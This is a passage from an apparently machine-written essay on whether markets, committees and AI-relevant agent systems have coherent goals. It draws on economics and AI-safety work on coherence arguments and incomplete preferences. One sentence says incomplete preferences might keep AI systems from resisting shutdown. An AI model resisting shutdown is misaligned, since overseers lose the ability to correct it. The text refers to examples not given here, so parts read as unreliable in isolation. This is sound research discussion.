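Gita and Hugo together spend $24 each day, but on either day they could have bought the other day's total for $21. A single shopper who made these purchases would seem to prefer Monday's total of nine apples and six loaves to Tuesday's total on Monday, and to prefer Tuesday's total on Tuesday. No fixed utility function fits both choices, although Gita and Hugo each have simple and stable tastes.

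Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the 1970s how far this can go. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains their results for an economy in which people start with some goods and trade them. A person's *excess demand* is what they want to have at given prices minus what they already have. When we add up everyone's excess demand, only three properties are sure to survive:

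- Small changes in prices cause only small changes in demand.
- What people want to buy is worth the same, in total, as what they want to sell.
- Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu showed that any pattern of demand with these properties could come from a population of perfectly consistent consumers, as long as no price gets too close to zero. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch later proved that the result holds even when everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income.

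These theorems, like Arrow's, show what can happen, and don't show that real populations usually behave erratically. Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, observes that data on total demand over time rarely violate the consistency conditions. One reason may be that consumers vary. If people each switch suddenly from one product to another, but at different prices, total demand changes gradually. Kirman describes a result by Jean-Michel Grandmont in which sufficiently varied consumers produce well-behaved total demand even if all they do is stay within their budgets. The whole then looks like a sensible shopper, although its members need not be trying to maximise anything. The orderliness of total demand is therefore weak evidence about whether the market has preferences of its own or whether its members have any.

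### When one consumer can stand for many

In the 1950s the economist Terence Gorman worked out when a representative agent exists regardless of how income is distributed. The main condition is that moving a dollar from one person to another must not change total demand, so everyone must spend an extra dollar in the same way.

Suppose Ivo spends 70% of any income on food and Jo spends 20%. With incomes of $60 and $40, they spend $42 + $8 = $50 on food, the same as one consumer who spends half of a $100 income. If the government moves $20 from Ivo to Jo, they spend $28 + $12 = $40 on food. The single consumer who represents them now seems to care less about food, although Ivo's and Jo's tastes haven't changed.

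Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2023), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, say it is fair to conclude that Gorman's representative "almost never exists". But they also show that a representative exists in many more cases if its preferences can depend on who has the money. If incomes are fixed and everyone's preferences are *homothetic*, meaning that at given prices each person divides a large budget in the same proportions as a small one, the population always behaves like one consistent consumer. Ivo and Jo are an example. Their food spending follows the same formula as the price of their bets, and this is not a coincidence. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale pointed out in 1959 that such a consumer exists for a simpler class of preferences, while using an imagined market in bets to combine people's forecasts.

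A population may have something like a taste, but taxes and inheritances can change it suddenly. That makes it an odd candidate for a goal, because a goal should persist when conditions change.

Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, look at a different question, because economists often skip demand and simply assume a representative agent of the same psychological type as the people it stands for. For example, they may assume that each person has constant relative risk aversion. Such a person gets utility

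V(x; a) = (x^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a)

from a reward x, where a measures how much they dislike risk. "Constant" means that their attitude to gambling a given percentage of the reward is the same whether the reward is small or large. To avoid a 50–50 gamble between gaining and losing 10%, someone with a = 0.2 would give up about 0.1% of the reward, and someone with a = 0.8 would give up about 0.4%.

Suppose a group has one member of each kind, both receive the same reward, and the group maximises the sum of their utilities with equal weights. The group's relative risk aversion is then

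(0.2·x^(−0.2) + 0.8·x^(−0.8)) / (x^(−0.2) + x^(−0.8)).

This is about 0.76 when x is 0.01, exactly 0.50 when x is 1, and about 0.24 when x is 100. When the reward is small, a slight increase matters much more to the cautious member, so the group is almost as cautious as that member. When the reward is large, a slight increase matters more to the bolder member. The group therefore becomes bolder as it gets richer, which neither member does, so no single value of a describes it.

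The problem gets worse when each person has a separate share. The representative agent sees only the average amount, but the average of people's utilities usually depends on who gets what. If $10 for one person and nothing for another produces less total utility than $5 each, no function of the average can register the difference. Jackson and Yariv prove that a representative agent of the required kind exists only if

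V(x; a) = c·x + h(a),

so that each additional unit adds the same utility for everyone, however much they already have, and personal differences only add a constant. Economists hardly ever use such utility functions, because they imply that nobody minds risk.

This theorem allows a group to have a coherent goal. The group in the example has a utility function, the sum of its members' utilities, and it could rank any two rewards. The theorem only rules out a utility function of the same type as the members'. So anyone who infers a group's goal by imagining an average member is likely to get it wrong, even if the group does have one.

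### Agreement at the margin

A defender of representative agents can reply that trade removes the differences that matter. John Quiggin (2009), in *A snippet on representative agents*, gives the example of a market in which an orange costs twice as much as an apple. Anyone who would give up three apples for another orange will buy oranges until another is worth only two apples to them. In equilibrium, everyone who trades is willing to exchange two apples for one more orange, whether they have mostly apples or mostly oranges. On this view, the market price reflects a preference that everyone shares, and little is lost by treating the traders as one agent.

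This is a good point about small trades between people who buy both goods. But a reader commenting on Quiggin's article pointed out that someone who never eats apples has no such rate of exchange. If extra oranges arrive, the effect depends on whether they go to people who eat only oranges, only apples, or both. Another reader, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, objected that people also care about things they can't trade in small amounts, such as which laws exist or whether some information becomes public. Trade doesn't align people's preferences about these.

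Quiggin replied that he had meant only that differences in taste would have little effect on the standard macroeconomic models of the time. He accepted that other differences could matter, such as those that arise when people can't insure against risks or belong to different generations.

Even when everyone agrees at the margin, they agree only about the next orange. Gita and Hugo could both accept the going rate and still respond in opposite ways when it changes. Kirman similarly criticizes economists who construct a representative agent to fit a market's current equilibrium, because that agent may not fit the next one. He cites a study by Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe of rules that limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. These rules bind only some investors. A representative agent can still match the market after the rules come in, but it is not the same one as before, so a forecast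 based on the old agent would have been misleading.

### A representative who disagrees with everyone

Even if none of these problems arises, and a single utility function correctly predicts the population's total purchases at all prices and incomes, that function may not reflect the preferences of the people whose choices it summarises. The representative can prefer situation a to situation b when none of those people does.

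Michael Jerison showed in 1984 that a market can behave like a single consumer whose preferences conflict with those of everyone in it. In his example, which Kirman reports, two consumers have fixed shares of total income and fairly ordinary preferences. Their combined purchases are exactly those of a single consistent consumer. That consumer prefers what it buys in situation a to what it buys in situation b, but both real consumers prefer what they buy in b.

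The representative can rank a above b while both consumers prefer b when we infer its ranking from a long chain of choices at intermediate prices. This can't happen when the population directly turns down b's total in favour of a's. If the two consumers could together have afforded b's total when they chose a's, at least one of them could have afforded their own part of b, and so must like their part of a at least as much. In the chain, the representative is better off after each small change in prices if the consumers' gains and losses, measured in dollars, add up to a gain. But a dollar is worth more to a person at some prices than at others. If both consumers gain dollars when a dollar is worth little to them and lose dollars when it is worth a lot, every step can count as an improvement for the representative while both consumers end up worse off.

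In practice, the disagreement may be small. Jerison notes that in the 1984 example, a payment of less than 0.5% of total income would bring the representative into agreement with the consumers. He also constructs a much more extreme case, in which the price of a good doubles and the real consumers need 56% more total income than the representative does to make up for it. But this case includes a *Giffen good*, one that people buy more of when its price rises, and such goods are very rare. The disagreement must be small if the representative's preferences are homothetic, as they are in most macroeconomic models. So Kirman seems too harsh to treat the problem as a reason to abandon representative agents altogether, though he is right that a policy the representative likes is not automatically good for anyone.

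The disagreement would be impossible if a social planner distributed income. According to *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (Jerison, 2023), if income is always distributed optimally by a planner's measure of social welfare, total demand is that of a representative consumer with the planner's preferences. But a representative can also exist when the distribution isn't optimal by any such measure, so the fact that a population buys as one person would doesn't show that anything is looking after its welfare.

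This separates the idea that a collective has a goal from the idea that its goal represents its members. When the workers voted on each premise, their company bought a device they all opposed, so a group can have a goal even if every member disagrees with it. But the company had a procedure that produced the decision, and it could then place the order. The representative consumer has nothing similar. If a new tax moves the economy from a to b, no part of the market registers that the representative is worse off, and nothing pushes the economy back towards a. The representative's preference for a summarises what people would buy at various prices, which fits the summed-effect reading much better than the whole-group one.

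### Traders who aim at nothing

Perhaps a market wants efficiency, in the sense that goods go to the people who value them most, rather than a particular bundle of goods. If a buyer values an item at $100 and it costs a seller $60 to supply, a sale creates a gain of $40, whatever price they agree on. Markets are often good at finding such gains, though not necessarily because the traders are intelligent.

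Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested that explanation in 1993 by comparing markets of human traders with markets of programs that had no intelligence. Ladley (2012) describes the experiment in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Twelve traders, divided into buyers and sellers, took part in a *continuous double auction*, in which buyers can call out bids and sellers offers at any time, and a sale takes place when a bid meets an offer. The traders were business students in some markets and, in others, programs that picked prices at random between 1 and 200 without learning or remembering anything.

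One kind of program chose any price in this range at random, even one that would lose it money. The other kind also chose at random, but never a price that would lose it money. Gode and Sunder measured *allocative efficiency*, the proportion of the available gains from trade that a market achieved, under five patterns of supply and demand. Markets of students and markets of random traders who avoided losses both came close to 99%, while markets of unrestricted random traders achieved about 90%.

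These results make it hard to infer the traders' aims from the market's success. They also weaken the case for attributing the aim to the market itself. A simulated agent's success at hitting a very large target is weak evidence that it was trying. An efficiency of 90% is evidently a large target, since traders who were indifferent even to their own losses could hit it.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute the claim that the auction's rules were responsible for most of the market's efficiency. Gode and Sunder presented the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. But a real market cannot impose it, because the organisers don't know how much a buyer values the goods and have no reason to stop her from bringing more money than that. The restriction comes from the traders, who refuse deals that would make them worse off. This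 is a very modest kind of rationality, but it means the traders have at least one aim, and it accounts for the difference between 90% and 99% efficiency.

Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the random traders found the right price. With human traders, prices soon settle near the level at which supply equals demand. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 1.70 for people and 8.53 for random traders who avoided losses. Gjerstad and Shachat compare the random traders' market to a wheat exchange where one buyer pays $624 for a contract, the next pays $371 and a third pays $736, with similar swings the next day. When programs estimated from past trades which offers others would accept, and then chose the most profitable one, the standard deviation of prices was 1.74, almost the same as for people.

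Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, now draws the more cautious general lesson that only some market outcomes are robust to how intelligent the traders are. Efficiency seems fairly robust. It held up under all five patterns of supply and demand, which is the kind of stability we look for in a goal, but the auction's rules and the traders' refusal to take losses explain it completely. As with Bennett's thermostat, saying that the market wants efficiency adds very little once we know the mechanism. A stable price looks more like the result of a search, but it appears only when the traders themselves learn from earlier trades, and each of them is searching for a profit.

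## Whether a system that cannot be exploited must have a goal

Traders searching for a profit don't leave free money lying around for long. This suggests an argument that a market must have a goal, whatever its traders want and however its auctions work:

1. If nobody can drain a system of resources by trading with it, the system behaves as if it were maximising a utility function.
2. Nobody can drain a competitive market in this way.
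3. So a competitive market behaves as if it were maximising a utility function, which is in effect to have a goal.

The second premise is roughly true. If a series of trades with a market guaranteed a profit, traders would repeat it until prices moved enough to eliminate the profit. The first premise is a *coherence argument*, and it is much more controversial.

### From avoiding losses to having a utility function

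The town committee's majorities preferred the library to the park, the park to the road, and the road to the library. Suppose the committee has chosen the road, and a contractor charges $100 for each change of plan. Dee and Eli vote to pay the fee and switch to the park. Dee and Fay then vote to switch to the library, and Eli and Fay vote to switch back to the road. The committee has now paid $300 and is back to its original plan.

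In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) explains how such stories support requirements of rationality. In some possible situation, an agent that violates such a requirement would pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which decisions it would face. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) adds that competition may gradually select for agents that behave as if they were maximising something, even if nobody designed them to.

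John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what this behaviour requires when outcomes are uncertain. Call any assignment of probabilities to outcomes a *lottery*, and write L(ω) for the probability that lottery L gives to outcome ω. They proved that some utility function u satisfies

L is at least as good as M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω)

if the agent's preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and meet two other conditions. *Continuity* rules out abrupt reversals when probabilities change slightly. *Independence* means that mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.

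Exploitation does not appear in this theorem. The contractor's fees give the committee a reason to avoid cycles, but an agent could avoid cycles without comparing every pair of options, so completeness needs a separate argument.

The first premise also has to specify what the utility function is about, because a constant function fits any behaviour. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), the AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell count only the state in which a system ends up. Suppose the committee can switch to any plan each month for free, but only the plan it has in December matters. If it always keeps the plan it started with, it will choose the road over the library when it starts with the road, and the library over the road when it starts with the library. Both choices can be optimal only if the two plans are equally good. The same goes for the park, so only a constant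 utility function makes this policy optimal. If the function could also reward what the committee does along the way, any policy would fit some function.

A committee that never changes its plan therefore isn't maximising anything of interest. But no contractor can make money out of it either.

### Committees with vetoes

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) uses systems like this to attack the first premise. Suppose two people share a pizza and both must agree to any change. One cares only whether it has pepperoni, and the other only whether it has mushrooms. They will swap a plain pizza for a pepperoni one, and a pepperoni pizza for one with both toppings, but they won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one or the reverse. Their joint preferences are incomplete, but nobody can drain them of money because those preferences contain no cycle.

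Having no preference is different from being indifferent. An indifferent pair would give up the pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza and a penny, but here the pepperoni lover would still refuse. One person can also lack a preference in this way. Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, argues that someone may be of several minds about goods that can't be compared by how much of one common benefit they provide, without necessarily being irrational. *Choices without preferences* (2025) offers a similar explanation of why people often stick with what they already have, a habit that economists usually treat as an anomaly.

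Wentworth plots such preferences with the pepperoni lover's utility on one axis and the mushroom lover's on the other. The plain pizza is at (0, 0), pepperoni at (1, 0), mushroom at (0, 1) and both at (1, 1). The pair accepts a change if it lowers neither number. The *order dimension* of a set of preferences is the smallest number of axes needed to represent them this way. Preferences with an order dimension of one are complete, because any two points on a line are ranked. The pizzas need two axes, and if a third person wanted olives, the eight possible pizzas would need three.

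With a finite number of options, a committee whose members all have vetoes can reproduce any preferences that contain no cycles. Wentworth concludes that wherever we would explain an unexploitable system as one utility maximiser, we could explain it as a committee of them instead. The committee may be only a way of describing the system, since one undecided person's preferences would have the same structure. But Wentworth suspects that the human mind does contain several agents that negotiate with one another.

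### Wealth as a hidden state

Preferences can also have gaps because a system's choices depend on its past. Wentworth imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but prefers Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. These preferences become consistent if we count "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as separate states that look the same from outside. The traveller can't move directly between these two states, so never shows a preference between them.

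In a market, the hidden state is the distribution of wealth. Ivo spends a larger share of his money on food than Jo does, so the bet between them affects what they buy. Together they spend $62 on food if Ivo wins and $38 if Jo wins, though their total wealth is $100 either way. An observer who knew only the total would see the market's demand for food change because of a bet on something else. The market also has no preference between the two distributions, because moving from one to the other would require one of them to give money away.

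Wentworth thought this was why economists often can't find a representative agent. On this view, the market can't be exploited even though it has no utility function, so the first premise of the argument that it has a goal is false.

### A contract about pizza

Four years later Wentworth gave up this position. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, had pointed out that traders can sign contracts as well as exchange goods. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, develop the idea with themselves as the example. John and David share a pizza and have these utilities:

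| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Someone sometimes offers to replace John and David's current pizza with another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. No utility function fits these choices. If we treated the missing preferences as ties, mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni, so mushroom would equal pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* when an agent prefers one option to another but can't compare either with a third.

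Suppose John gives up his veto on moves from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David gives up his on moves from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair then ranks every topping, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Whether this is a good deal for David depends on which offers come up. If they start with an anchovy pizza, for example, John's concession doesn't help David, and David can no longer block a switch to pepperoni.

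Wentworth and Lorell solve this problem by making the concessions random, with probabilities chosen so that the overall chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same. Suppose John and David start with cheese and will get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. With both vetoes in place, they end up with mushroom 10.4% of the time, anchovy 16.8% and pepperoni 23.2%. In the right contract, John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of 7/9, which they settle by a single draw when they sign. The chance of mushroom then falls to 5.6%, and the chance of pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom, rises to 28.0%. The chances of anchovy, cheese and sausage don't change.

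Whichever way the draw goes, the pair now acts like a utility maximiser. If David gives up his veto, the ranking is complete. If he keeps it, only anchovy and pepperoni remain unranked against each other, and a utility function can treat those two as equal. Wentworth and Lorell infer that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable whenever the members can make contracts, because some deal would always benefit all of them. They present this as an intuitive argument that still needs a rigorous proof. The argument also requires both kinds of offer to be possible, since a pair that never has a mushroom pizza can't gain by replacing it with pepperoni.

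The pair's goal depends on their bargain as well as their utilities, because the bargain sets how much weight each person's utility gets. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about people who have the same beliefs. If no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for another, their policy maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. When John and David both give up their vetoes for certain, they maximise the plain sum, which is 5 for pepperoni and 4 for anchovy. The random contract instead maximises a sum in which David's utility counts double, so pepperoni and anchovy both score 7.

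### Looking ahead instead of signing

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell had refuted only one short-sighted way of choosing with incomplete preferences. Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza and know that someone will offer them anchovy for it, and then pepperoni for the anchovy. If John vetoes the anchovy because he dislikes it, they miss the pepperoni. If they compare whole plans, they will accept the anchovy, because ending up with pepperoni beats keeping mushroom. They don't need to rank anchovy against pepperoni to do this. They can also avoid a series of trades that leaves them worse off by never choosing something worse than an option they have already turned down. For instance, if they had swapped pepperoni for anchovy, they would refuse to swap the anchovy for mushroom, because mushroom is worse than the pepperoni they gave up.

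If the pair can't foresee the offers, it may miss out on pepperoni, but it won't know what it has missed and will have no reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell anticipated part of this reply by suggesting that a designer, or a process such as evolution, might adjust a short-sighted system's preferences in advance. Thornley accepts that this could happen, but this is a narrower claim than saying that capable agents will complete their own preferences. The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to leave gaps in AI systems' preferences so that they don't resist being switched off.

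Petersen (2023) formalizes and proves the reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen's rule lets an agent follow any plan that is acceptable now, as long as no other such plan was better from an earlier point of view. An agent that plans ahead with this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. So an agent does not need complete preferences to avoid either mistake.

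Wentworth objected in a comment that the agent has just moved the problem to the start. Once it has picked a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. In the pizza example, if John and David think ahead about the three random offers, they will reject always using their vetoes, because the contract is better for both. By Harsanyi's theorem, any policy that they can't improve on for both of them maximises some weighted sum of their utilities.

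Petersen answers that we shouldn't confuse what an agent does with what its preferences required. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay, and we can then predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. Similarly, someone who watched John and David for one evening would see a single maximiser, and would correctly predict the rest of the evening by treating them as one. But they might settle on different weights each evening. The only stable preferences would then be those they share, such as pepperoni over mushroom and sausage over everything else, and an observer should attribute only those to the pair.

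Petersen also asks whether an agent that keeps meeting unexpected options will gradually complete its preferences, and proves a limit on how far this can go. The proof assumes that options fall into separate classes and that two options are comparable only if they are in the same class. The pizzas don't fit this assumption, since John and David agree that both mushroom and anchovy beat cheese but disagree about which of the two is better.

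### When the members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem does not hold for people with different beliefs. In Critch and Russell's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

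No robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities can carry out this agreement. Suppose the weights are r for Alice and 1 − r for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r and splitting it scores 20, so the robot gives it all to her only if r is at least 2/3. By the same calculation, it gives everything to Bob only if 1 − r is at least 2/3, and the two weights can't both be that large because they add up to 1.

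Critch and Russell show that each person's weight should change as evidence comes in, rising or falling according to how well their beliefs predicted what the robot observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and Alice gets the whole cake.

Ivo and Jo's shares of the money change by the same rule when their bet pays out. So the hidden state that made the market's spending depend on its past may be part of an efficient agreement between people with different beliefs, and it doesn't show that the market is wasting anything.

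This supports the claim that contracts remove waste more than it supports the claim that they produce a goal. Critch and Russell prove that the robot's policy is optimal for a single imagined agent, but a strange one that acts as if a coin toss had already settled both whose beliefs are true and whose utility counts. In practice, the robot will favour whoever turns out to be right about the colour of a cake. An observer who saw it give Alice a red cake and inferred that it was built to feed her would be wrong about who gets the next cake if that one was green.

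### Failing to reach an agreement

People may fail to agree on a contract that would benefit all of them. Suppose John always gives up his veto. If the numbers in the table measure how much each of them cares, both gain as long as David gives up his veto with a probability above 4/9. John wants the probability to be 1, and David wants it to be as close to 4/9 as John will accept. If each holds out for the best terms, they may keep their vetoes and continue to miss out on the pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell mention bargaining breakdown as the one way their members could end up with a wasteful arrangement.

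Contracts also take effort. When David's probability is 7/9, the agreement is worth as much to each of them as a 4.8% chance of moving up one place in their own ranking. Two hungry people might reasonably decide that this isn't worth discussing. Wentworth and Lorell ask economists who deny that markets have a representative agent why they aren't rich, since anyone who arranged the missing contracts could charge for it. Some people do get rich this way, for example by selling insurance. But an arranger can profit only if the contract is worth more to the members than it costs to find them, persuade them and hold them to it. A market with many such contracts may come closer to having a single utility function than one with few, but it won't necessarily get there.

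Strangers in a crowd usually find it too difficult to coordinate. Suppose the people running from the rain in the park could use a second shelter a little further away. They might all prefer a scheme that sent a random half of them there, because it would prevent a crush. But they would have to find out what the others wanted, agree on a way of picking and stop anyone from changing their mind on the way. They can't do this in the thirty seconds before they get soaked, so they crowd under the first roof. Nobody can take money from the crowd by exploiting this mistake, so nothing pushes it to behave more like one agent. It can be unexploitable for as long as it lasts without having a goal.

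Signing a contract also requires the members to know about one another and to intend to be bound together, which is close to having a shared intention. A collective whose members have no such intention can still acquire a goal without a contract, and we have reason to expect one when something has selected or trained the whole for its results. Honeybees can't make contracts, but a swarm compares nest sites well, presumably because colonies that chose badly were less likely to survive. Most of the people who wrote a language model's training text never had the chance to agree on what the model should do, but developers adjust it as a whole, much as Wentworth and Lorell imagine a designer adjusting a system's preferences in advance.

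## Testing whether the whole predicts better than its parts

When selection or training has shaped a whole, an observer still has to find out whether it has a goal. Jørgensen and colleagues propose that we credit a group with agency when we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a single rational agent. The predictions must also stay accurate when someone interferes with the group or its surroundings.

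### Two routes to the same answer

The test compares two causal models. The detailed one is a *causal game*, which lists the components' decisions, the chance events around them and the results they care about, and records which of these affect which. It also includes the rule that determines each variable, so we can ask, for example, how a committee member's way of voting would change if higher taxes stopped paying for better roads. A component is an agent with a given utility function if, however the rest of the game works, no other decision rule would give it a higher expected utility.

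The simpler model replaces the components with one agent. It is a *causal abstraction* of the detailed model if it correctly predicts what the detailed model does, including under interventions. Suppose the detailed model contains the three members of the town committee, the simple one contains a single committee that wants low taxes, and an experimenter doubles the cost of road repairs. We can work out how each member votes and then translate the votes into a decision. Or we can first translate the change into "the committee faces higher costs", and then work out what a single agent that wants low taxes would do. Both routes must lead to the same decision:

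translation of (the result of intervention *i* in the detailed model) = the result of (the translation of *i*) in the simple model.

The equation must hold for every intervention that has a translation, and also when nobody intervenes. If chance plays a part, the two sides of the equation must give every outcome the same probability.

### The actor and the critic

In actor-critic learning, the actor maximises only the reward the critic predicts, and the critic maximises only the accuracy of its predictions. Kenton and colleagues suggested that we could treat the pair as one agent that maximises the actual reward, but they gave no argument for this. Jørgensen and colleagues give an argument for the case of a single decision.

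A hypothetical program sends a delivery van by motorway or by back roads. The van arrives before noon 70% of the time by motorway and 20% by back roads. Customers tip 90% of the time if it arrives before noon and 10% otherwise. The chance of a tip is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 by motorway and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 by back roads. These are also the critic's best predictions, because predicting the average reward minimises the squared error. The actor picks the motorway, which has the higher prediction, and a single agent that wanted tips would do the same.

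Suppose customers start to prefer afternoon deliveries, so the two tipping rates swap. The critic's best predictions become 0.34 for the motorway and 0.74 for the back roads, and the actor changes route. A single agent that wanted tips would also change route. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree in this way for any probabilities.

This is a clear case of a goal that belongs to the whole and to neither part. The critic would do just as well if it correctly predicted that the van would never earn a tip. But the simple model has no critic, so some interventions on the pair have no equivalent in it. For example, if an engineer freezes the critic's predictions before the customers change their minds, the actor will keep choosing the motorway and earn fewer tips, because the pair pursues tips only while the critic can learn.

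### Parts that never adjust

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that can rule out a collective agent without any experiment on the whole. It has three conditions:

- Every intervention in the simple model corresponds to a possible intervention in the detailed one.
- The simple model's description of what the group responds to leaves out no information.
- The rules behind the components' decisions stay the same however the rest of the system works.

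Under these conditions the group is not a non-trivial agent, because its own rule never changes either.

The third condition concerns rules rather than individual acts. A thermostat keeps the same rule even when someone turns the heater into a cooler, and a thousand thermostats together are no more flexible. The same may be true of a honeybee swarm. If the way scouts dance is entirely inborn, the swarm will keep choosing roomy hollows even if they become deadly. By this strict standard, the agent is the swarm together with the natural selection that shaped it. The swarm alone still has a goal in a looser sense, because it tends to reach the same result by different means.

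The second condition keeps us from inferring an agent from a misleading description. For example, a shop might put umbrellas by the door whenever it rains. If we record only whether the sky is cloudy, and rain then becomes more common on cloudy days, the shop will seem to have changed how it responds to clouds.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Real groups rarely match a simple model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how closely one fits. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen has the utility function

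U = a·q − b·q² − d·Q²,

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world's. Pollution benefits the country up to a point, while the world's total harms everyone. The numbers a, b and d differ from one citizen to another.

In the detailed model, every citizen of every country is a player, and the outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. In the simple model, there are just five players, the countries. Each has a utility function of the same form, with its own numbers A, B and D, and so chooses

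q = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q.

The researchers then lower the citizens' values of a, as a tax or a campaign against pollution might. They train a neural network on 1,000 of these interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into a new A/B for each country, and test the resulting predictions on 500 more. The table compares the average error, summed over the five countries, with the error from always predicting the pre-intervention level of pollution.

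| Voting rule | Error of the country model | Error of predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the *VCG* rule, citizens report their utility functions and the country chooses the pollution level with the highest total utility. Payments give each citizen an incentive to report honestly. The sum of the functions has the same form as each citizen's, so each country is exactly the kind of agent the simple model assumes. The small remaining error comes from estimating the translation from examples.

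Under the *median* rule, the middle vote wins. Different citizens can be in the middle after different interventions, so the country may not behave like one agent with the assumed kind of utility function. It still comes close, and predictions that treat it as such an agent have an error 89% lower than predicting no change.

The third rule picks one citizen of each country at random as dictator and follows that citizen's preferences. Each dictator is perfectly coherent and has a utility function of exactly the right form, so an observer who knew all five dictators could predict the outcome precisely. But the simple model gives each country a single set of preferences, whichever citizen is chosen. The citizens' values of *a* range from 0.35 to 0.65, while an intervention lowers them by at most 0.1, so the choice of dictator often matters more than the intervention. The model did even worse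 than predicting no change, probably because the network fitted random differences between dictators as if they were effects of the interventions.

A country with a *permanent* dictator would pass the test easily, since the translation could ignore everyone else, but its goal would be the dictator's. Similarly, Pettit thinks a group with one all-powerful spokesperson may be just an individual with helpers. So passing the test doesn't show that a goal belongs to the whole group. An observer also has to check whether a model of one member would predict the group's behaviour equally well. One way is to change the other members' preferences and see whether the group's behaviour changes.

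### What a good fit leaves open

The country model's success is less impressive than it looks in the table, because A/B can take whatever value fits. Suppose a country's pollution is 2, the world's is 10, and D/B is 0.5. The formula fits if A/B is 2 × (2 + 0.5 × 10) = 14. If the country then raises its pollution to 3 for no good reason, and the world's total rises to 11, the formula still fits if A/B is 17, as if the country now liked pollution more. As long as the citizens' preferences determine the outcome in some regular way, a network can learn the value of A/B that reproduces it. Low errors therefore show that the outcome is predictable, but not that the country is weighing benefits against harms.

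Jørgensen and colleagues compare their model only with a constant guess, though they present the simulation as a theoretical illustration that puts simplicity before realism. A better comparison would be a network that predicts pollution directly from the interventions, without treating countries as agents. If that network did equally well, the idea that countries have goals would not have improved the predictions.

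A bad fit can also be misleading, because the researchers may have guessed the wrong formula for the country's utility function. They gave it the same form as its citizens', but Jackson and Yariv showed that a group can have a coherent goal of a different kind from its members'. A country might also pass the test only because the researchers tried small changes in taste, and it might stop acting like one agent after a war or a change in the voting rule.

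The result also depends on how the components reason. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example of two agents with the same utility function, which we can picture as two coworkers choosing a file format. Both get 2 if they both use the new format, 1 if they both use the old one and 0 if their formats differ. If both use the old format, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new one, so the pair fails the test even though its members want the same thing. That seems right, since the five friends who all wanted to go to the bar but stayed at home weren't acting as one agent either. If each coworker instead assumed that the other would adapt, the pair would pass.

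Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim that rational, goal-driven behaviour is all there is to agency. A representationalist would still want to know whether anything inside the group encodes the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They point out that the goal of winning a tennis match is hard to distinguish from the goal of winning it by a certain margin, which is a good reason to doubt that behaviour identifies one exact goal. But how well a model fits is also a fact about the system, and some goals, such as losing the match, are a very poor fit for a player who is trying to win.

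Their practical objection is more serious for large groups. If two mice want the same cheese and one moves away from it, the other must work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Calculating what such agents will do becomes exponentially harder as the number of possible decisions grows. Language-model agents pose a further difficulty. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that behaviour reveals a goal only under strong assumptions, such as optimal choice, which these agents are unlikely to meet.

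### Do groups of AI agents form goals of their own?

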